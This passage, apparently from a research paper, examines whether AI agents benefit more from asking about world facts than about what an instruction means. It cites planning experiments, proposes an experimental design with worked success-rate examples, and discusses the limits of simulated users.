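The fourth prediction is that questions about facts in the world help an agent more than questions about what an instruction means. The trial of TiCoder found a large benefit from asking about meaning, but its tasks were small functions, which left little else to ask about. In *World State Generator*, Task-to-Quiz and the planning experiments, agents had no user to question and could only investigate for themselves, so their behavior is indirect evidence about the prediction.

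In the planning experiments, agents could safely inspect the current state, and had the budget to do so before every step of the best plan, but they seldom did. They also recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes. Liu and colleagues likewise found that agents' reluctance to explore was a main obstacle to understanding their environment. Letting agents ask questions may therefore achieve little unless they also get better at noticing what they don't know. The agents in *World State Generator*, however, made good use of information about failed steps, which they received without asking. This fits the prediction that facts are valuable, but it also suggests that recognising the need for a fact is a separate difficulty.

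A direct test of the prediction would use instructions with two gaps: an ambiguous phrase and a missing fact about the world. Some agents would not be allowed to ask questions, some could ask only about the phrase, and others only about the fact. The experimenters would judge success by the final state of the world, since a user who shared an agent's mistake could approve the wrong result.

The result would depend largely on the choice of instructions. Suppose an agent guesses the meaning of the phrase correctly 95% of the time and the fact 60% of the time, independently, makes no other mistakes, and always gets a correct answer when it asks a question. It succeeds in 57% of cases if it can't ask anything, 60% if it can ask only about the phrase, and 95% if it can ask only about the fact. If the two guessing rates were reversed, asking about the phrase would help more. Researchers would therefore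 need a sample of instructions that people had actually given to agents, because instructions written for the experiment would reflect the writers' view of which gap matters.

Such data are harder to get than benchmark results. Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations are common in research on engineering agents, while evidence from real work or sustained use is more limited. An easier method is to have a language model play the user and answer from a hidden list of facts. This can show whether an agent asks a useful question and acts on the answer. But the simulated user always has the fact on its list, whereas a real user may not know that Dana is at a client's office or may be wrong about when she will be back. The simulation also can't show how many questions real users will answer before they decide to phone Dana themselves because it would be quicker.
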